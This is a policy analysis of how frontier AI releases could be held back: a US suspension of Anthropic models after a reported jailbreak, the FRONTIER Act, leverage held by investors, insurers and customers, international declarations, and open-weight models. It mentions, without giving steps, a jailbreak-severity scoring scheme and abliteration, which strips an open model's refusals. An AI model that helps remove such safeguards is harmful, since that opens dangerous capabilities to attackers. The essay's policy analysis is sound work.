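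Negotiation ended the suspension. On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" and a promise from Anthropic to work with the government on release standards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old ones, the case for the suspension looks weaker. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

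The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees its weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export-control bureau had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. A bill now in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have that power. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. It is also hard to see how a rule about military intelligence in particular countries could justify a ban on all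 foreigners. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued over the order but dropped its case when access returned, so the case didn't settle the question.

### Ad hoc orders and rules stated in advance

An official with wide powers can act quickly, even against a danger that no legislator foresaw. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after its launch. If Amazon's researchers had found a way to give every customer the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, waiting months for a new regulation would have been reckless.

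But Anthropic could not have known in advance what would trigger the order or what would end it. Six days after the letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, including whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria would restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A good release rule would settle all three points before anyone had to apply it.

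Anthropic has since drafted part of such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it requires, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. A statute could allow immediate suspension for the most severe class of jailbreak and set a deadline for fixing the others. Someone independent would have to do the scoring, since a developer would be tempted to give low scores to flaws in its own model.

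If the same report had reached the European Commission after August 2026, the Commission could have evaluated Fable 5 and held a formal dialogue with Anthropic before calling for a withdrawal. The AI Act sets out these steps and the fines, and a company can challenge a decision in court. But the Act's standard, "necessary and appropriate", is hardly more precise than the language Lutnick relied on, so a company in Europe still wouldn't know the threshold in advance.

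The suspension has also made cooperation less voluntary in the United States. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers choose whether to submit new models to the government before release. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next company to cooperate, Kessler answered that developers now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models' distribution. A company that expects a letter like the one Anthropic received may accept conditions that no law imposes. Mayer Brown notes that on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request.

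### The FRONTIER Act and the administration's objection

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required transparency and outside audits and, in return, blocked state AI laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* called this an attempt to make the trade politically workable. In 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from another bill. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same month as the draft.

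Obernolte, who had also signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

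- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also have to publish and follow a framework with its own risk thresholds, and pay for a yearly audit.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need continuing assessment by a private verifier licensed by the government.

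If Company B in the example had made $600 million in each of the three years, its total of $1.8 billion would be too low to require a verifier. Whether it needed a framework and an audit would depend on its AI spending. The penalty for failing to report, publish or audit could reach $1 million a day, so a company that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million. This is a much stronger deterrent than the state penalties.

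Unlike the state laws, the bill defines how much risk is acceptable. It requires safeguards good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, which a fixed limit would not. For example, a hypothetical model that brought $50 billion in benefits could carry a 4% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, since the expected loss would be $40 billion. The company and its customers would receive most of the benefits, while people who had never used the model could bear much of the loss.

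The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer could not use another AI model's careless release as an excuse to reveal the same information. The bill's compute threshold is less carefully designed, because the official in charge could raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can move its figure in either direction.

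The bill would require a large developer to file a registration statement before developing or deploying a frontier model, but the statement would only need to give details of the company and its owners. The verifiers would have to report at least every six months. Less than six months passed between GPT-5.5 and Astra, so a developer could release a major new model between two routine reports. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases credited the bill with "meaningful emergency response authority", which would matter more than routine reports for stopping a dangerous release.

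The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, including the White House accord. Broadband Breakfast described the June executive order as a retreat from stricter oversight and said it was unclear whether the administration would back the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Kessler expects more rules on releases but told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A poor rule could indeed slow American developers without making anyone safer. But the administration had just imposed a binding restriction on two models, so its preference for voluntary arrangements leaves developers subject to government orders without a published rule.

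### Statutes that refer to an outside standard

If Congress did decide to forbid unsafe releases, it would have to avoid fixing a 2026 test in a law that might last for decades. A statute can refer to a standard that another organisation writes and updates, in several ways:

- It can name a particular edition. Everyone then knows what the law requires, but the test goes out of date.
- It can require compliance with the latest edition. The test stays current, but the outside body can change companies' legal duties on its own.
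- It can let an agency adopt each new edition, after public comment. This takes longer, but an official is responsible for the decision.
- It can treat a company that meets the standard as complying with the law, while allowing others to prove compliance in another way.

The EU uses the last method. Developers can rely on an approved code of practice until formal European standards are ready. After that, a developer that meets those standards will be presumed to comply. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, but doesn't require them to meet any particular one. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would treat a developer as complying with some of the bill's requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules. Illinois's requirements for that developer would then change whenever the EU's rules did.

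The FRONTIER Act would let each verifier propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the government would approve when it granted the licence. This would allow verifiers to improve their tests without new legislation. But one verifier might approve safeguards that another would reject, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but by then the harm might have happened. A minimum test common to all verifiers would reduce this risk.

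The main objection to referring to outside standards is that it gives public power to a private body. Voters can't remove the board of an industry organisation, and its members may compete with the companies it regulates. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set binding wages and hours for the rest. If Congress required every developer to obey whatever test the Standards Authority for Frontier AI published, a company that failed could challenge the law on similar grounds. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a system in which a private company calculates telephone charges, because the federal regulator keeps the final decision. An AI law would therefore be safer from such a challenge if an agency could reject or change each test before it became binding.

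People also need to be able to read the standard. Standards organisations often sell their documents, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in free access to standards that form part of EU law. For a release test, the agency could publish the method, the passing score and its reasons, and keep only the questions secret.

Agency approval need not take long. Suppose an industry body proposes a harder cyberattack test, the public has 30 days to comment and the agency has another 30 days to decide. The new test could be in force after about two months, less than half the time between GPT-5.5 and Astra. The FRONTIER Act delays changes to its compute and revenue thresholds by at least 180 days, which would be too slow for a test like this. In urgent cases, the statute could let the agency tighten a test immediately for 60 days, if it published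 its evidence and the company could appeal.

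## What investors, insurers and customers can require

Investors, lenders, insurers and customers can write a release test into their contracts without waiting for Congress to require one. But each has leverage only at certain times, and most need evidence that developers don't always publish.

| Channel | Who can use it | When it binds | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition in a funding round | Large investors, mostly in private companies | Before they pay, or before each instalment | A pass from an agreed tester |
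| Board seat or vote | Holders of shares with voting rights | When directors meet or shareholders vote | Internal test results and safety cases |
| Shareholder proposal | Investors in a listed company | At the annual meeting, usually only as advice | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| Disclosure in a share offering | Buyers of the shares and the market regulator | When the company sells the shares | Proof that a statement was false or misleading |
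| Loan covenant | Banks and bondholders | Until the company repays the loan | A clear definition of a breach and regular reports |
| Insurance terms | Insurers | When a policy starts or renews, and after a claim | Test results and a record of past losses |
| Purchase contract | Companies and governments | When they sign or renew, or discover a breach | A certificate for the exact model and configuration |

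### The price of a three-month hold

Suppose a developer's model fails an agreed test, and fixing it would delay release by three months and cost $2 billion in revenue. The developer has also borrowed $20 billion and promised its lenders, in a covenant, not to release a model that has failed the test. If it breaks the covenant, its interest rate rises by 0.5 percentage points, which costs $100 million a year. The extra interest would take 20 years to reach the $2 billion lost by waiting, so a developer that considered only money would release the model.

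Revenue somewhat overstates the loss, because a developer that isn't selling a model saves some computing costs. But if the hold cost only $1 billion in profit, that would still be ten times the yearly penalty. Other conditions would have more effect:

| What happens if the developer releases the model | Cost to the developer | Enough to make it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rises by 0.5 points for one year | $0.1 billion | No |
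| Interest rises by 2 points for five years | $2 billion, spread over five years | Not quite |
| An investor withholds $10 billion, and the developer raises it by selling shares 20% below their value | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| The developer loses a deposit | $3 billion | Yes |
| Customers who supply a fifth of its $17 billion quarterly revenue stop buying for three months | $3.4 billion | Yes |

The customers' figure is close to Anthropic's actual position. *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that two customers supply about a fifth of its revenue. All the figures in the table assume that the breach is discovered. If the developer thought it had an even chance of hiding a failed test,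 the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion.

Lenders can often demand immediate repayment after a breach, which could ruin a developer that was short of cash. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could have repaid $20 billion at once.

Anthropic's financial commitments give it a reason to release models sooner. It earns most of its revenue from customers' usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Its prospectus warned that slower growth could therefore increase the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company must pay Google $111 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage". Lenders could make it easier to delay a release for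 safety reasons by suspending any revenue targets while an auditor confirmed the delay. Suspending the targets would cost lenders much less than a penalty large enough to force a delay would cost the developer.

### Investors' leverage before they pay

Investors can demand the most from a company that needs money and has few other offers. Anthropic was in the opposite position when it went public in November 2026. Investors wanted to buy several times as many shares as it was selling, and it priced them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If one investor had insisted on a release threshold, Anthropic could have sold the shares to another.

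A large investor has more room to negotiate in a private funding round. The contract can depend on a judgement about what a model can do. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The clause concerned the sharing of revenue and technology rather than safety, but an investor could use a similar panel to decide whether a model had passed a safety test before paying the next instalment.

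OpenAI needs public investors less than its plans once suggested. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, so prospective buyers cannot read about its safety holds in a public prospectus. In September Altman said it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening in safety (The Indian Express, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, 2026). Staying private protects OpenAI from the stock market's quarterly pressure, but outsiders also learn less about how it weighs revenue against safety.

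### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus, which it made public on 26 October, devotes about 94 pages to risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Some concern release decisions. The company says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will identify every capability it ought to restrict. It may discover dangerous abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. New models might also develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

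Anthropic also explains in the prospectus that holding a model back is costly because new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and it calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The company describes the returns on its safety spending as uncertain. In Mowshowitz's reading, it told investors that it would not slow development unless the rest of the industry did too.

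Anthropic has warned people buying its shares that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. This doesn't commit it to hold back any particular model. American law lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the prospectus contained a materially false or misleading statement, which gives a company reason to keep its description of its release policy accurate but also vague. The warning may still make it easier for Anthropic to hold back a model, because shareholders will find it harder to claim later that a delay misled them.

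Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI companies need a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone other than investors. Such a document would support a shared threshold if it had to include test results and the level at which the company would stop a release. Investors could then compare developers before buying shares, which general warnings about catastrophe don't allow.

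### Who has the votes

Shareholders in a listed American company can propose a resolution for the annual meeting. Even a resolution that wins a majority is usually only advice to the board, and a developer can release several models between meetings. For the 2025–26 season, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped ruling on most disputes over which proposals a company could leave out, so shareholders who objected to an omission had to go to court.

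Some of the best-known shareholder votes on AI were about general ethics. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a request from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. A similar proposal at Netflix won 43.3% that June. Neither proposal covered the capability level at which a company should hold back a model. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit, coordinates investors who similarly ask companies to publish principles on ethical AI. A company could satisfy all of these requests and still release a model that failed a safety test for cyberattacks.

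At several frontier developers, outside shareholders couldn't impose a release threshold even if they agreed on one. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta through shares with ten votes each. A proposal he opposed would win only about 26% of the vote even if two-thirds of the other votes supported it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at annual meetings. Those shareholders had identified a real financial risk but lacked the votes to make the company address it.

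Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share. Those matters include shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Alphabet and Amazon, the largest outside investors, each own around a tenth of the company but hold shares without general voting rights. This prevents two competitors from voting on Anthropic's releases, but they are also the investors best able to judge its technology.

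The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors. Trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted in a forum comment. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Trust could replace directors who ignored a failed safety test, but by then the model might already be on sale.

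Observers have long doubted how secure the Trust's power is. Before its terms were public, the blog AI Lab Watch warned that stockholders could apparently overrule it. Mowshowitz says that under the structure in the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The Trust's independence from ordinary shareholders supports a release threshold only if the trustees want one.

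OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more direct power: it appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. The directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security matters. OpenAI accepted these terms in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its restructuring. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that OpenAI might ask them to change the agreement if its structure lowered the price of its shares.

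Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its public mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares for this reason, though demand in November was strong. Delaware law lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue over a failure to strike this balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would have been enough. But courts usually defer to informed directors who have no personal interest in the decision, and people who own no shares can't bring such a suit, even if a model has harmed them.

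### Why insurers have little influence over the largest risks

Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that covers only part of the loss has less reason to offer a discount for passing a safety test. Suppose an insurer covers the first $1 billion of losses and sees a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. Its expected payout is $1 million a year, while the expected harm is $100 million a year. Even if passing a test removed the danger completely, the fair discount would be only $1 million a year.

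Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. An exclusion leaves a developer to pay for its own accidents, which may make a rich developer more cautious, but one that can't afford the claims could go bankrupt and leave its victims without compensation.

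A few insurers tie cover to a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, insures AI agents and has created a standard, AIUC-1, that requires outside testing. The standard is useful to a business that wants to deploy an agent for customer service, but it does not set a release threshold for the underlying model. The model's developer could go on selling the model even if the agent's maker lost its cover after a failed test.

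An insurance pool could give developers a financial interest in one another's safeguards. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance for each reactor, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute. If AI developers had a similar arrangement, each would want to know whether its competitors had passed their tests. But Congress made nuclear operators join their scheme, and a careful AI developer would have little reason to join a voluntary pool with careless ones. Congress also limited the operators' total liability, so the public could still bear the largest losses.

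### What customers can refuse to buy

Customers may have the most immediate leverage. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and can reduce their spending or leave. The New Republic reported that the two biggest are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Both develop their own AI models, so either might use a safety clause to delay a competitor. A contract would therefore need an independent tester to decide whether a model had passed.

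Most buyers care mainly about their own use of a model. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it for purposes with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency could follow this rule by rejecting a model, but the developer could still sell that model to everyone else. To support a release threshold, a purchase contract would have to let the customer cancel if the developer released a failed model to anyone. One customer is unlikely to give up business over a risk that falls mostly on other people. A group of customers could agree on a single clause and share the cost of enforcing it. The deployers' council that large companies founded in November 2026 could bring such a group together.

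A large customer can also push against safeguards, as the US government has shown. It wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. The dispute was about permitted uses, not a release threshold, but a developer that depended on one government for much of its revenue might find it just as hard to withhold a model that the government wanted.

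### Investors who own the whole market

A shareholder who owns only one developer and a pension fund that owns part of every listed company can reach different conclusions about the same release. Suppose an early release would add $2 billion to the value of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, but carry a 0.1% chance of an accident that destroyed the developer and cost other listed companies $5 trillion. The developer's shareholders as a group would gain $2 billion and expect to lose $1.5 billion, so they would favour release. A fund that owned 1% of every listed company would gain $20 million and expect to lose $65 million, so it would favour waiting.

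Diversified investors' exposure to the whole market is the best reason to expect them to support a shared release threshold. They can't escape an economy-wide disaster by selling one company's shares, and they own stakes in several competing developers, so they gain little when one wins sales from another. A threshold that covered every developer would suit them better than one that held back only the most careful.

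But these funds also have a lot to lose if AI slows down. The New Republic reported that AI stocks accounted for nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, and Dagens PS reported that they fell sharply after Amodei's September essay. If AI companies were worth $20 trillion, a 1% fall would cost their shareholders $200 billion, about 30 times the expected loss from the accident in the example. Some of that fall might soon reverse, but a fund manager whose clients compare results every quarter would notice it immediately. Deaths and other harms that don't reduce company profits would not appear in the fund's results.

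If a fund that owns 1% of the market helps to prevent an accident, it receives only about 1% of the financial benefit but pays the full cost of its campaign. Funds could share that cost by campaigning together, but this would create a legal problem. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal output. Funds that jointly asked AI developers to hold back products could face a similar claim. They would run much less risk by asking each developer to publish its test results, or by asking Congress for a threshold that applied to all developers.

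## Including other countries and open-weight models

An act of Congress could stop American developers from releasing a model that failed a test, but a developer elsewhere could still train an equally dangerous one and release it worldwide. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues that national regulation alone can't solve the problem, because no country has a monopoly on developing AI and the harm can spread everywhere.

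Models with published weights are harder still to control. The US government could get Claude Fable 5 taken offline in June only because every user depended on computers that Anthropic controlled. TechCentral points out that no authority can do the same to a model whose weights are public. Users can also remove such a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress the model's tendency to refuse requests.

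### The Paris text of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Accounts of who took part differ. Executives from seven companies attended, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026), but more companies signed. BetaKit counted six governments and ten companies, which matches the list in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which was still open to additions. The next day, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway,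 Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but his government did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already gives evaluators a few days with a model could argue that it complies. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public directory, which could include test tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. This may be the most useful promise for a shared threshold, because governments that have never tested a frontier model could compare results from several developers.

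The text also commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. It doesn't specify a level of risk or capability, so two countries could recognise very different standards and both keep the commitment. On this point it requires less of companies than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to set its own thresholds.

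Developers must be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That covers a model running on the developer's own computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded. On open weights, the developers only acknowledge that people could remove safeguards and that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of openness. A stricter clause might have lost some signatures, since Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models and Hugging Face distributes other developers' weights.

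The presidency's announcement set out no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, which suggests that even the signatories do not expect a single rule soon. The British government wants to take up international standards again when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

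An earlier appeal came closer to describing a shared threshold. Twenty-two political leaders called on 21 September for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to consider a new institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The institution could set standards and bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds, but the leaders did not define those thresholds. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign.

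### The United States and China

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

An incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent running in one country attacked a hospital in the other, and the hospital's government needed to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel would not commit either country to hold back a model. The dialogue could eventually cover release tests, but each government would first have to decide what it wanted the tests to prevent.

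China already has rules that apply before release. It requires certain generative AI services to undergo security assessments and file details of their algorithms with the authorities, as a column in Observer explains. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, these duties apply to services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt research and internal use, so they act as a threshold for release rather than a limit on development.

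A technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 sets pass marks for the assessments. A model should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Chinese regulators focus largely on content control, social stability and national security, while the American debate has concentrated on catastrophic misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model that gives acceptable answers about Chinese politics could still be able to break into a company's network. The Observer column suggests that the United States could adapt parts of the Chinese system. The procedure would be easier to adapt than the questions, since it shows that a government can make companies file before they launch.

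Beijing is also suspicious of the calls to slow down. Observer reports Chinese concern that American AI leaders are coordinating to limit China's ability to catch up. Amodei has given this concern some basis by proposing to restrict transfers of advanced chips to China, and he acknowledges the tension between slowing the frontier and keeping the American lead. China is much more likely to accept a fixed limit on capability, which would let its developers catch up, than a limit on each company's progress from its current position or tighter chip controls, which would widen the gap.

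### A six-month hold and a four-month lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Suppose closed developers agree on 1 January to hold back a new hacking ability for six months. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model will have the same ability around 1 May, two months before the hold ends.

Now suppose trusted partners use one of the closed models during the hold to repair 1,200 serious software flaws, at a rate of 200 a month. They would finish just as the six-month hold ended, but 400 flaws would remain when the open model arrived after four months. The hold would still have given them a four-month head start. Its last two months would be much less useful, because attackers could use the open model while the closed developers' ordinary customers were still waiting for access.

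The table shows how long before the end of a hold an open model would catch up, for different lags.

| Length of hold | Lag of 2 months | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month before | After the hold | After the hold |
| 6 months | 4 months before | 2 months before | After the hold |
| 12 months | 10 months before | 8 months before | 4 months before |

The hold might itself change the lag. Open-weight developers learn from closed models, for instance by training on their answers. They couldn't do this with a model that nobody outside the company can use, which would lengthen the lag. But if the hold also stopped the leaders' research, their rivals could keep working and gain ground. Customers tired of waiting might switch to open models and so help pay for better ones. If someone stole the held model's weights and published them, the lag would disappear.

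The measured lag also depends on the starting date, because a lag between public releases leaves out the time a closed model is used inside its company. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If an open model matched such a system four months after the announcement, it would be about five and a half months behind the first internal use. A six-month hold that began with internal use would end about two weeks after the open model appeared.

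A coalition should therefore track what open models can do during a hold and not rely on an average lag. It could agree to end the hold early if an open model acquired the same ability. It would first need to run the agreed test on that model, because a model that matches the leaders on general benchmarks may still be well behind them at hacking or virology.

### Open release and a stricter threshold

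Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, and he released his company's latest model with open weights. His argument is strongest for cybersecurity. A hospital or a small software company can run an open model on its own computers, look for flaws in its own code and fix them without asking an American company for access. Outside researchers can also study the model's inner workings, which few developers of closed models allow.

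Publishing a model's weights also protects users from governments that might cut off their access. At the G7 summit in June, soon after the order against Fable 5, Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. The scheme could meet some of the demand for powerful models without publishing their weights, but the partners would still need the US government's permission.

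Broad access helps only if defenders can use it faster than attackers. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days, though many customers take much longer to install the fix. A new virus has no comparable fix and may spread for months before anyone has a vaccine. A dangerous biological capability is therefore a much stronger reason to keep weights closed than skill at finding software flaws. Giving models away can also win users for Tang's company, which competes with better-known closed developers, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

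The earlier risk budget for 20 groups of attackers a year supports a stricter threshold for open-weight models. Determined groups can remove an open model's safeguards, so the most it could be allowed to multiply their chance of success would be 1.5, the limit without safeguards, rather than 6. Developers of open models would therefore have to stop at a lower level of capability than developers of closed models to keep within the same accepted risk.

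Even 1.5 may be too high, because people keep improving a model after its release. Suppose a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 at release, and better tools and further training later raise that to 2. The added yearly risk would grow from 0.08 to 0.2 percentage points, twice the budget of 0.1. The developer of a closed model could then tighten its filters or withdraw the service. Neither would work once the weights are public, so an open-weight model would need a margin of safety from the start. Evaluators should test an open-weight model without its safeguards and after a serious attempt to train it for the dangerous task.

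Most open models would pass such a test, since most are far below the frontier in biology and cyberattack. If a model failed, its developer could first offer access through its own computers, then publish the weights once software companies had fixed the flaws the model could find. The developer could also leave the most dangerous biological data out of training. A stricter threshold would have the least effect on developers in countries that did not adopt it.

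### Market access, mutual recognition and chip controls

| Remedy | Effect on developers abroad | Effect on open weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test as a condition of market access | Strong if they want to sell there | Can keep businesses and download sites from offering a failed model | Attackers can download it elsewhere |
| Mutual recognition of test results | Makes joining cheaper | Allows one test before publication | Developers may choose the most lenient tester |
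| Stricter threshold for open weights | None unless their government adopts it | Prevents publication in countries that adopt it | Some users lose the benefits of openness |
| Controls on chips | Slow them down whether or not they agree | Delay future models | No effect on published models, and they discourage cooperation |

Hassabis's plan would eventually make access to the American market depend on passing a test, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how a US-based body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The threat of losing American customers would matter much less to a Chinese company that sold mainly at home and gave its weights away than to one with many customers in the United States.

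Smaller countries have less leverage over developers. Suppose holding back a model would cost a developer $2 billion, and the developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue. A country that supplied 3% of that revenue could withhold at most $600 million a year, so the developer would lose less by leaving that market. Four such countries with the same requirement could withhold $2.4 billion, which is more than the hold would cost. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a coalition of middle powers that would pool their purchasing power around common standards, but warns of serious collective action problems and of separate deals with Washington that could break up the group. These countries would also want a say in the test. TechCentral observes that Hassabis's plan gives no African government a say in which models reach its market.

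Under mutual recognition, a developer would have its model tested once and several countries would accept the result. More than 30 countries already do this for the security of computer products through the Common Criteria arrangement, but they generally recognise one another's certificates only up to the second of seven levels of assurance. Governments might be equally reluctant to rely on a foreign test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, especially if the tester could not show them the questions.

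Countries could accept each other's test results without agreeing on a threshold. If a British institute found that a model succeeded in 40 of 96 simulated attacks, or about 42%, Canada could accept that figure and ban the model under a 30% limit, while Japan allowed it under a 50% limit. This would suit governments that want to keep their own approaches, as Takaichi does. It would work for a hosted service that the developer can block in Canada. It would not work for open weights, because Canadians could download them as soon as the developer published them in Japan, so the most lenient country's threshold would in effect apply everywhere.

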